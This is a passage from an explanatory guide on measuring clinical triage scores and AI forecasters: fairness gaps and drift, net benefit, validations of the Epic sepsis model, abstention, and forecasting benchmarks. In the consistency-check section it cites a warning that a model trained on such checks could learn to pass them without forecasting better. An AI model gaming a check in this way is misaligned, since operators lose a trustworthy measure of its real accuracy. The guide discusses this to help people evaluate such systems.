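The size of the smaller group largely determines the margin of error when comparing two groups. Suppose a minority made up 10% of the patients in the sepsis study from the first section, with the same base rate as everyone else. The minority would have about 105 of the 1,049 cases, and the margin of error on the difference in FNR would be almost 10 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 400 minority cases, which would require roughly 120,000 hospital stays across both groups.

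For false positive rates, the margin would be only 1.2 points, because patients without sepsis are so much more common. The gap in missed cases, which matters most in an emergency, is therefore the hardest to check when the condition is rare. A small gap in false alarms is not evidence of a small gap in missed cases, so reporting only the more precise figure could mislead.

Davis and colleagues ran into these limits with 1,739,666 operations. In their first test of the model for deaths, sensitivity was 8.6 points higher for women than for men, with an interval from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. They made no comparison for patients who were neither Black nor White. The later data include 19,688 operations on Asian and Pacific Islander patients, or about 500 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, each quarter would have about five deaths for measuring sensitivity. A hospital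 can pool several years of data to get a narrower interval, but it will then take years to notice a change.

Comparing large groups can also hide differences between the smaller groups within them. Suppose 100 patients with sepsis fall into each of four groups, and the score misses 50 older women, 26 younger women, 26 older men and 50 younger men. The FNR is 38% for women and for men, and also 38% for older and for younger patients. The gap between 50% and 26% appears only when sex and age are combined. But five characteristics with two values each produce 32 combinations, most of them small, and some will show large gaps by chance. It makes sense to choose a few combinations in advance, where there is a specific reason to expect harm, and to treat unexpected gaps elsewhere as leads to check on new data.

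Group labels can also be missing or wrong. In the later years of Davis and colleagues' data, about 83,000 operations fall under none of the four race categories, more than twice the combined total for Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American patients. If the unlabelled patients differ from the others, comparisons among labelled patients won't show the difference. The source of the label matters too. The cost study's hospital records contained patients' own descriptions of their race, while ProPublica used the sheriff's office's classification.

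For the invoice assistant, an operator can avoid some of these problems by changing only the supplier's name and country on a test invoice and comparing the advice. The operator assigns the group, so the test doesn't require group records. If the advice differs, the name or country affects it, but the test can't measure how often the assistant wrongly rejects real invoices from each country.

Many developers don't choose a fairness measure at all. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a review of 20 studies in which fewer than a quarter reported any fairness metric.

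### How a gap can open after release

A system that passed a fairness check before release may fail one later. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) calls this *fairness drift*, meaning that performance changes differently across groups. It can happen when the data change for only one group, or when an update helps one group more than another.

Davis and colleagues trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then checked them every quarter until 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged. They recalibrated a second copy whenever its calibration across all patients worsened, as hospitals usually do.

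The unchanged pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell more for Black patients, which opened a gap. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups, but the gap remained. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three unchanged models. Updating returned this gap to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia.

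In the pneumonia model, the calibration gap between men and women shrank instead, because the unchanged model became less well calibrated for men and stayed about the same for women. Updating the model then improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a larger gap than there would have been without the update. An operator who tracked only this gap would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse, and that the update had done harm.

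These results are exploratory and come from a population that was 91% male. The researchers tested many trends without a formal correction for multiple testing, although they used a stricter significance threshold (1% instead of 5%). The results don't establish how common fairness drift is, but they show that keeping a model calibrated for all patients together doesn't keep its performance equal between groups. With so few women in the data, an overall average mostly reflects the model's performance for men.

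A hospital can guard against this by comparing each group's results with that group's own baseline, as well as tracking the gap between groups, and by checking every update on each group before putting it into use. Deciding how large a gap should lead the hospital to pause a system is harder, because doctors would then go back to their own judgement, which may have a larger gap that nobody has measured.

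## Which signals are informative in triage?

Triage means deciding who gets attention first when staff can't attend to everyone. A triage score helps only if it moves urgent cases towards the front of the queue early enough to matter. A hospital therefore needs to know how many urgent cases the score misses at the threshold in use, how many patients staff examine for each true case, and how much warning they get. AUROC measures none of these, because it summarises performance across all thresholds, including ones no hospital would choose.

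### One score on two wards

Suppose a hospital uses a score with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on two wards of 1,000 patients each.

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 50 | 20 |
| True alerts | 40 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 4 |
| False alerts | 95 | 98 |
| PPV | 30% | 14% |
| Patients examined per true case | 3.4 | 7.1 |

If the score ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well on both wards, its AUROC is the same on both. But staff on the second ward examine twice as many patients for each case they find. The second ward also has fewer alerts (114 instead of 135), so a dashboard that counted only alerts would make the workload there look lighter.

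Limited staff time can also lower sensitivity. If staff on the first ward can examine only 100 of the 135 flagged patients and choose among them at random, they will find about 30 of the 50 cases, so sensitivity in practice is 59% instead of 80%. Examining the highest-scoring patients first would help only if the score also ranks patients well within the flagged group.

### Weighing missed cases against false alerts

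To choose a threshold, the hospital has to decide how many false alerts it would accept to find one more case.

Suppose examining a sick patient brings a benefit $B$ and examining a healthy one does harm $H$. If doctors consider examining and not examining equally good when a patient's risk is $t$, then $tB = (1-t)H$, so $H/B = t/(1-t)$. At $t$ = 10%, the ratio is 1/9, so the harm of nine unnecessary examinations equals the benefit of finding one case. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that at 5%, leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily.

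*Net benefit* uses this ratio to subtract false positives from true positives:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \cdot \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

With $t$ = 10%, following the alerts on the first ward gives $0.040 - 0.095/9 = 0.029$. This is as good as finding 29 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alerts. The hospital can compare that figure with two policies that need no score:

| Policy | Base rate 5% | Base rate 2% |
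|---|---|---|
| Follow the alerts | 0.029 | 0.005 |
| Examine everyone | −0.056 | −0.089 |
| Examine no one | 0 | 0 |

Following the alerts has a higher net benefit than examining no one exactly when PPV is above $t$, and a higher net benefit than examining everyone exactly when the share of unflagged patients who have the condition is below $t$. The alerts are therefore worth following for any $t$ between 1.2% and 30% on the first ward, and between 0.5% and 14% on the second. For doctors who set $t$ at 20%, they are worth following only on the first ward.

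### Decision curves and objections to them

A *decision curve* plots net benefit against $t$, with the two simple policies as reference lines. Vickers and colleagues introduced the method in 2006. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* notes that the highest possible net benefit is the base rate, which only a perfect model reaches. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) defines a model's clinical utility as its net benefit minus that of the better simple policy, and calls a model "clinically harmful" if its utility is negative at any threshold.

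Each point on the curve assumes that doctors treat every patient whose estimated risk is above $t$. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) specifies that this rule is for calibrated scores. If a score estimates everyone's risk at twice its true value, a threshold of 10% will flag patients whose true risk is only 5%, so the hospital should recalibrate the score before applying the threshold.

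A hospital can choose between models without knowing the exact ratio of the profit from a true positive to the loss from a false one. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* considers these quantities impossible to measure in most applications. But if doctors agree that $t$ lies between 5% and 15%, and one model is better throughout that range, that model is the clear choice. Without any agreed range, the method can't be used, as *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) points out.

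The choice is harder when two models' net benefit curves cross within the range. Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, observe that no ready summary then shows which model is better, and propose a weighted average over thresholds. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), the Brier score is also such an average, but it covers every possible cost ratio. The paper suggests averaging only over the relevant interval, such as 5% to 20%.

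*The continuous net benefit* (2024) identifies a less obvious assumption, that the model performs as well on the patients for whom a given threshold is right as it does on patients overall. This may not hold in the sepsis data from the first section, where the score had a specificity of 87.6% overall but 67.8% for patients over 69. At $t$ = 5%, its alerts improve on the better simple policy by 14 net cases per 1,000 patients overall, but by only 10 per 1,000 in the older group. If doctors use this low threshold mainly for older patients, the overall curve overstates the gain.

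Net benefit also gives every false alert the same weight. On a busy night, the first false alert takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but the fortieth may delay care for a seriously ill patient. A hospital should therefore check the number of alerts per shift as well as the net benefit curve.

### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

Epic Systems, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, released a sepsis score in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The software computed the score every 15 minutes, and they counted 6 or more as an alert.

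Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The score had an AUROC of 0.63. It missed 1,709 cases (67%) and flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total). Clinicians had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

The score identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the cases where it could have added to what doctors were already doing. That is one for every 38 flagged stays, far fewer than one in eight.

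Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, attributes the difference to how each side defined sepsis and its onset, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh argued that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not consider its analysis wrong.

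Epic replied that the threshold in the study was low, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company recommends a higher threshold for doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but the score would still miss at least the 67% of cases it missed in the study, and its AUROC would remain 0.63.

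The dispute over timing matters more. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Such a score can rank patients well without giving any warning. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only scores from before treatment began.

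### What the second version changed

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 stays in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems, they chose the threshold in each that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

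| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate in the stays analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per true case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning before clinicians suspected sepsis | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

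The new version was better than the first in all four systems. On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%.

The hospitals rank differently depending on the metric. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Michigan had the lowest AUROC but the longest median warning time. Michigan catches 60% of cases at a threshold of 14 and would catch fewer at Emory's threshold of 37.

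A median warning time also doesn't show how much the warnings vary. In Oregon, the median was 3.4 hours, but about a quarter of the correct alerts came no earlier than the clinicians' own first response. These figures cover only the cases the score caught, so a hospital could lengthen its median warning by missing the cases that develop fastest.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy of a sepsis prediction model in nine Boston-area hospitals, without showing clinicians the scores. Across 198,494 stays, 2.9% of patients had sepsis by the definition used to train the model, but only 1.2% did by the definition used for American quality reporting. Under the second definition, AUROC was higher (0.94 instead of 0.89), but the reported PPV was lower (6.8% instead of 11.4%). Changing the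 definition of sepsis can therefore improve one metric and worsen another even when the model stays the same.

Easy cases also raised the overall AUROC to 0.89. Two thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and almost none of them had sepsis. Among patients who were admitted, for whom the decision is harder, AUROC was 0.75.

At a threshold of 9, the score detected 82.4% of sepsis cases and flagged 21.2% of all stays. Over the study period, it flagged about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 had sepsis (a PPV of 11.4%). Following these alerts does more good than harm only if missing a case is at least eight times as bad as responding unnecessarily. Many doctors would accept that ratio for a quick bedside check, but fewer might accept it for starting antibiotics.

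### Counting patients or counting alerts

The software produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. The choice between counting patients and counting alerts has a large effect on the result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the source of the table in the first section, did both with an untuned copy of Epic's second version:

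| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

For patients with sepsis, the per-patient analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so earlier false alerts did not count. For patients without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Half of these patients left within about five hours, which gave the software little time to raise a false alert. The median stay for patients with sepsis was almost seven days.

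The analysis per prediction is closer to a nurse's experience because it counts alerts as they arrive. It took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, so an alert nine hours before sepsis would count as false even if it was useful. A hospital that adds patients to a watch list once a day should look first at the figures per patient, and one that sends a nurse at every alert should start with the figures per prediction.

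Many hospitals mute repeated alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that silencing each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV remained low. In the per-prediction analysis, muting lowered AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an early false alert, which silenced the alerts closer to onset. A hospital that uses muting should therefore measure missed cases with muting switched on.

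### Adding language models

Most sepsis scores use structured data such as vital signs and test results. Language models can also extract information from written notes, such as a nurse's remark that a patient seems confused. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, lists an early pilot of COMPOSER-LLM, which combines the two kinds of data. Its PPV was 32% to 36% at a sensitivity of 68% to 72%, or about three flagged patients per true case. These results look much better than the Epic figures, but the pilot was small, and different patients or a different way of counting alerts could explain part of the difference.

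Language models also advise members of the public on whether to seek care. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, identifies missed warning signs as the main safety risk when people check their symptoms, and also counts needless alarm as a risk. These errors correspond to missed cases and false alerts. An operator should report both, because a model that told everyone to go to hospital would never miss an emergency but would alarm many people needlessly.

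The framework recommends silent trials before release and continued monitoring afterwards, partly because people change how they phrase questions as they get used to a model. An operator should also record where users actually go for help, because participants in Bean and colleagues' study often didn't use the model's correct suggestions.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

An operator evaluates a triage system that abstains when its confidence is low by plotting the system's accuracy on the cases it handles against *coverage*, the share of all cases it handles.

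Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, sets out when a stricter confidence cutoff helps. Raising the cutoff from $a$ to $b$ removes the cases with confidence between those values. Accuracy on the remaining cases goes up only if the removed cases were less accurate than the ones above them. For accuracy never to fall at any cutoff, this must hold for every pair of values:

$$\text{accuracy}(a \le c < b) \;\le\; \text{accuracy}(c \ge b) \quad \text{for all } a < b,$$

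where $c$ is the system's confidence. Calibration isn't necessary. The system could state 90% whenever it was right 60% of the time, as long as more confident cases were more often correct.

Doku tested the condition on 10,000 hospital stays, using a model that assigned each patient to one of 12 care pathways for insurance approval. The model did not judge how urgently patients needed care.

| Confidence cutoff | Coverage | Accuracy on the cases kept |
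|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rises at every step, as the condition requires. But a hospital that wanted 93% accuracy would still have to route 97% of patients by hand, so the system would save little work.

The condition failed in a test on film ratings, where confidence depended on how many past ratings the model had for a user and a film. For new users, withholding the least confident quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. But the number of past ratings doesn't show whether a user's taste has changed. For ratings from a later period, withholding the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035.

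The same could happen in a hospital that measured confidence by the amount of data on each patient. If a new strain of bacteria changed the relation between readings and sepsis, the patients with the most data could have the most misleading scores. For the later film ratings, disagreement among five versions of the model was a better guide. Withholding the quarter of predictions on which they disagreed most reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

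When the condition is rare, accuracy is as poor a guide in triage as it was for the sepsis score, so the operator should also plot missed urgent cases against coverage.

Abstaining also moves work to people, who make mistakes too. Suppose a system would make errors in 4% of its 700 most confident cases and 20% of the other 300. If it handles every case, it makes 88 errors. If staff take the 300 uncertain cases and are wrong 10% of the time, the total falls to 58. If they are overloaded and wrong 25% of the time, it rises to 103. Doku describes a separate line of research, *learning to defer*, that takes the expert's likely performance into account when deciding which cases to hand over.

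The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives no usable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of all sepsis cases in the four systems. At Michigan, counting them as missed would lower sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. Clinicians may have recognised many of them without help, but the score did not move them up the queue.

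### When an alert changes the outcome

Early treatment can make a correct alert look like a false positive (see the first section). Alerts can also cause patients without sepsis to be recorded as having it. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient had signs of organ dysfunction, a test for infection and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order the test and the antibiotics for a patient whose organ dysfunction had another cause, and the records would then show a correct alert.

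The table applies each effect to the first ward from the earlier example.

| | Alerts change nothing | Treatment prevents 20 cases | Alerts create 20 apparent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded true positives | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Recorded false positives | 95 | 115 | 75 |
| Recorded missed cases | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 86% |
| PPV | 30% | 15% | 44% |
| Base rate | 5% | 3% | 7% |

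The score is the same in all three columns, but it looks worst where it does the most good and best where it leads doctors to give unnecessary antibiotics.

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that the second effect may have inflated their results. They give two reasons for thinking it was small: recorded sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version. The second reason is more convincing, because a stable sepsis rate can't rule out either effect. If alerts prevented 20 cases and created 20 apparent ones, every number in the table would return to its value in the first column.

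Silent testing avoids the problem because nobody acts on the scores. Dutta and colleagues could test silently because their hospitals had not yet started using the alerts. The hospitals in the four-system study already depended on alerts for patient care, so the researchers could not switch them off.

Even the death rate among patients with sepsis can mislead, because it depends on which patients are diagnosed. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of death among patients with sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the Epic model. They warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, and the hospital then also diagnoses 50 patients with milder cases, one of whom dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the hospital has saved no additional lives.

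A trial can avoid this by showing alerts for a random half of patients and comparing deaths among everyone admitted, whatever their diagnosis. At Michigan, where 0.6% of patients died in hospital, such a trial would need about 86,000 stays in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%.

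## Which signals are informative in forecasting?

The operator of a forecasting system may wait months or years for an outcome, whereas a hospital often learns within days whether a patient had sepsis. Even once outcomes are known, accuracy scores are hard to interpret because some questions are much harder than others. One event, such as an oil shock, can also decide dozens of questions at once, so a run of good forecasts may reflect a single lucky guess.

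### Scores on different questions

Suppose one system forecasts events that each have a 5% chance of happening, and another forecasts events that each have a 50% chance. If both give exactly the right probabilities, their expected Brier scores (mean squared errors) are 0.0475 and 0.25. A system that gives 20% to every event in the first set has an expected score of $0.0475 + 0.15^2 = 0.07$, which is still far better than the score for exact probabilities in the second set.

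A *skill score* corrects for this by comparing the system with a baseline on the same questions:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Measured against the base rate, the careless system has a skill of −0.47. Both perfect systems have a skill of zero because the base rate is the best possible forecast within each set.

How good a system's forecasts look depends on the baseline. Suppose a central bank has cut rates at a quarter of its past meetings, giving a base rate of 25%. The price on a prediction market, where people trade on the outcomes of events, implies an 80% chance of a cut, and the system forecasts 75%. If the bank cuts, the squared errors are 0.56 for the base rate, 0.04 for the market and 0.06 for the system. The system beats the base rate, but its users could have got a better forecast free by looking up the market price. Where no market exists,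 the median forecast of a crowd is the next most demanding baseline.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that compares AI systems with people on regularly updated questions. For questions taken from prediction markets, its main leaderboard now subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so a negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports results for 39 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. On 57 market questions, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with the market's 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173.

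Subtraction removes the effect of difficulty only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the market is uncertain. Correcting for this moved the superforecasters' score only to −0.0179, but the correction could matter more for a system that answered an unusual mix of questions.

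Converting scores to a scale that is easier to read can cause problems. ForecastBench now publishes a *Brier Index*, $100(1 - \sqrt{\text{BS}})$, where 50 corresponds to always answering 50% and 100 is perfect. The superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. This happened because the benchmark adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions before converting a score, and the newer questions were harder. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, has acknowledged that the conversion need not preserve propriety. For a single question, the index depends on the absolute error, which rewards exaggerated forecasts.

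### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the operator wants to know whether a new version of the system improves the Brier score by 0.01. Both versions should answer the same questions, so that difficulty largely cancels when the operator subtracts one squared error from the other. If these paired differences have standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of questions needed to detect an average difference $\delta$ is

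$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the operator needs about 780 resolved questions. If the two versions answered separate sets of questions, and the squared error per question had a standard deviation of 0.2, each version would need about 6,300.

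The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of $m$ and the differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of questions grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the operator needs about 2,200 questions instead of 780. At 20 questions a week, asking them takes more than two years instead of nine months, plus the wait for the last outcomes.

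Small tests can detect only large differences. With 57 independent questions and the same standard deviation, a difference must be about 0.037 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Keeping the answers out of the test

An operator can get results immediately by asking about past events, which forecasters call a *backtest*. The danger is *leakage*, where the system has access to information from after the forecast date. A language model may have seen the outcome in its training data, or a web search may return an article written after the event.

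The safest test uses events that have not happened yet, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that this can take months or longer. ForecastBench still uses only questions that are unresolved when forecasters submit their answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent evidence, does not treat backtests as conclusive proof that AI systems match superforecasters, partly because many of the studies report leakage.

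When researchers test a system on past questions, they can reduce the risk that it finds the answers in its training data or through web searches. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used questions released after its models' training data ended. It also limited web searches to pages published and last updated before each question's release, and blocked prediction-market sites.

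A system can also get much of its score from the market price. ForecastBench gives entrants a price from ten days before their forecasts are due. According to Dominus, the benchmark's own test models had a typical Brier Index of 51.5 on market questions without this price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. An operator whose system can see a market price should therefore measure how much the system's forecasts improve on that price.

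In Dominus, 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price on the due date. Dominus claims that they did worse than the price they had been shown, but that price was ten days older, and a system that copied it exactly would also tend to do worse than the price on the due date.

### Consistency as an early warning

Consistency checks give results on the first day, and they are most useful if they also predict accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether they do in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 from news articles, all with known outcomes that came after the models' training. From these they generated groups of logically related questions for ten checks, and they asked the models each question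 separately.

They measured inconsistency as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For a claim and its negation, with probabilities $a$ and $b$, their formula is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

$V$ is zero when $a + b = 1$, and an error of a given size increases it more when a probability is close to 0 or 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but $V$ is 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second.

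The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A claim is no likelier than what it entails | 0.51 | 0.21 |
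| $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product rule was by far the most informative of these four checks. The negation check is the easiest to run, but its relation to accuracy reversed on the news questions. Part of the correlation is because stronger models do better on both the checks and the forecasts. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two question sets. The study covered few forecasters, all now old, and correlations across forecasters can't show which of a system's individual forecasts are wrong.

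Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from inconsistencies on some checks. This made the forecasts more consistent on those checks, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. They warn that a model trained to pass such checks could learn to do so without forecasting better.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on a newer system, GPT-5.1 with web search, using 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. They generated related versions of each question, collected a forecast and written reasoning for each, and trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts together. The table compares this method with alternatives. All figures are changes from the original forecasts. The last column covers groups of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 1.

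| Method | Brier score | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Train for accuracy and consistency | −9.3% | −86% |
| Train for accuracy only | −9.7% | −52% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Make the smallest changes that remove all inconsistency | −2.8% | −100% |
| Tell GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed all inconsistency did the least for accuracy, and one of them reduced it. Training for accuracy alone halved the inconsistency, and adding a penalty for inconsistency did not improve accuracy further. Most of the accuracy gain depended on the written reasoning. When the smaller model was given only the probabilities, the Brier score improved by just 2.7%.

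An example from Yuan and colleagues shows how removing a contradiction can damage a good forecast. A system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts can't both be right, because any win by five points is also a win by at least one. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this reduces the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025 but makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right. Choosing which forecast to change requires evidence about the election.

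The p-value for the main method's accuracy gain is 0.0012, but this probably understates the uncertainty. The test set includes forecasts of the same quantity for several dates, and the analysis resampled them as if they were independent.

A sudden rise in inconsistency after an update is a good reason to investigate. A fall in inconsistency is weak evidence of improvement if developers trained the system on the same checks, so an operator should keep some checks out of development.

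### How AI systems compare with people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. The institute listed the same limitation and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The test also can't establish equal accuracy. Its one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system means only that the data don't rule it out.

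Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having a team of professional forecasters compete with AI systems each season. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Score of the top AI team | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
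| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest season. This implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could have a moderate advantage, but a gap as large as those of 2025 is very unlikely. The AI team consisted of the ten best systems. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so an operator can't assume that an ordinary system does as well as the top ten.

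An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. But in Wilson's ranking for the summer season, the top four individual places went to professionals. With so many entrants, luck strongly affects who comes first. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

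The best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters on standard questions, and neither has a clear lead. Conditional questions, such as how a rate cut would change the chance of a recession, may be harder for AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that they did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier, and that a new benchmark was in preparation.

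### Distant events and fresh news

Events further away are usually harder to forecast. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Short-range questions resolve first, so early scores can overstate a system's accuracy. Suppose a system has a Brier score of 0.10 on one-month questions and 0.20 on one-year questions, and answers equal numbers of each. After six months, its average on resolved questions is about 0.10, although its eventual average will be 0.15. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raised this problem about ForecastBench, where the resolved questions were mostly short-range. An operator should report each time horizon separately and wait to report one-year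 accuracy until enough one-year questions have resolved.

News improves forecasts, so a fair comparison also needs forecasts made on the same date. Across 3,175 market questions, Dominus found that prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 ten days before the forecasts were due and 0.0767 on the due date. That difference of 0.0076 is nearly as large as the 0.01 improvement that takes 780 questions to detect. A system that forecasts on Friday could seem better than a market price from the previous week just because it had access to more news.

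An operator can also check whether the system plans to react sensibly to news. Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts it would give after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is:

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,(1 - P(B)).$$

A system might give a 60% chance that inflation falls, an 80% chance of a rate cut if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Its forecast for a cut should be $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 60\%$. A forecast of 70% would conflict with the other three. In Paleka and colleagues' study, however, failures on this check correlated only weakly with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites (0.20), and slightly negatively on news questions (−0.11).

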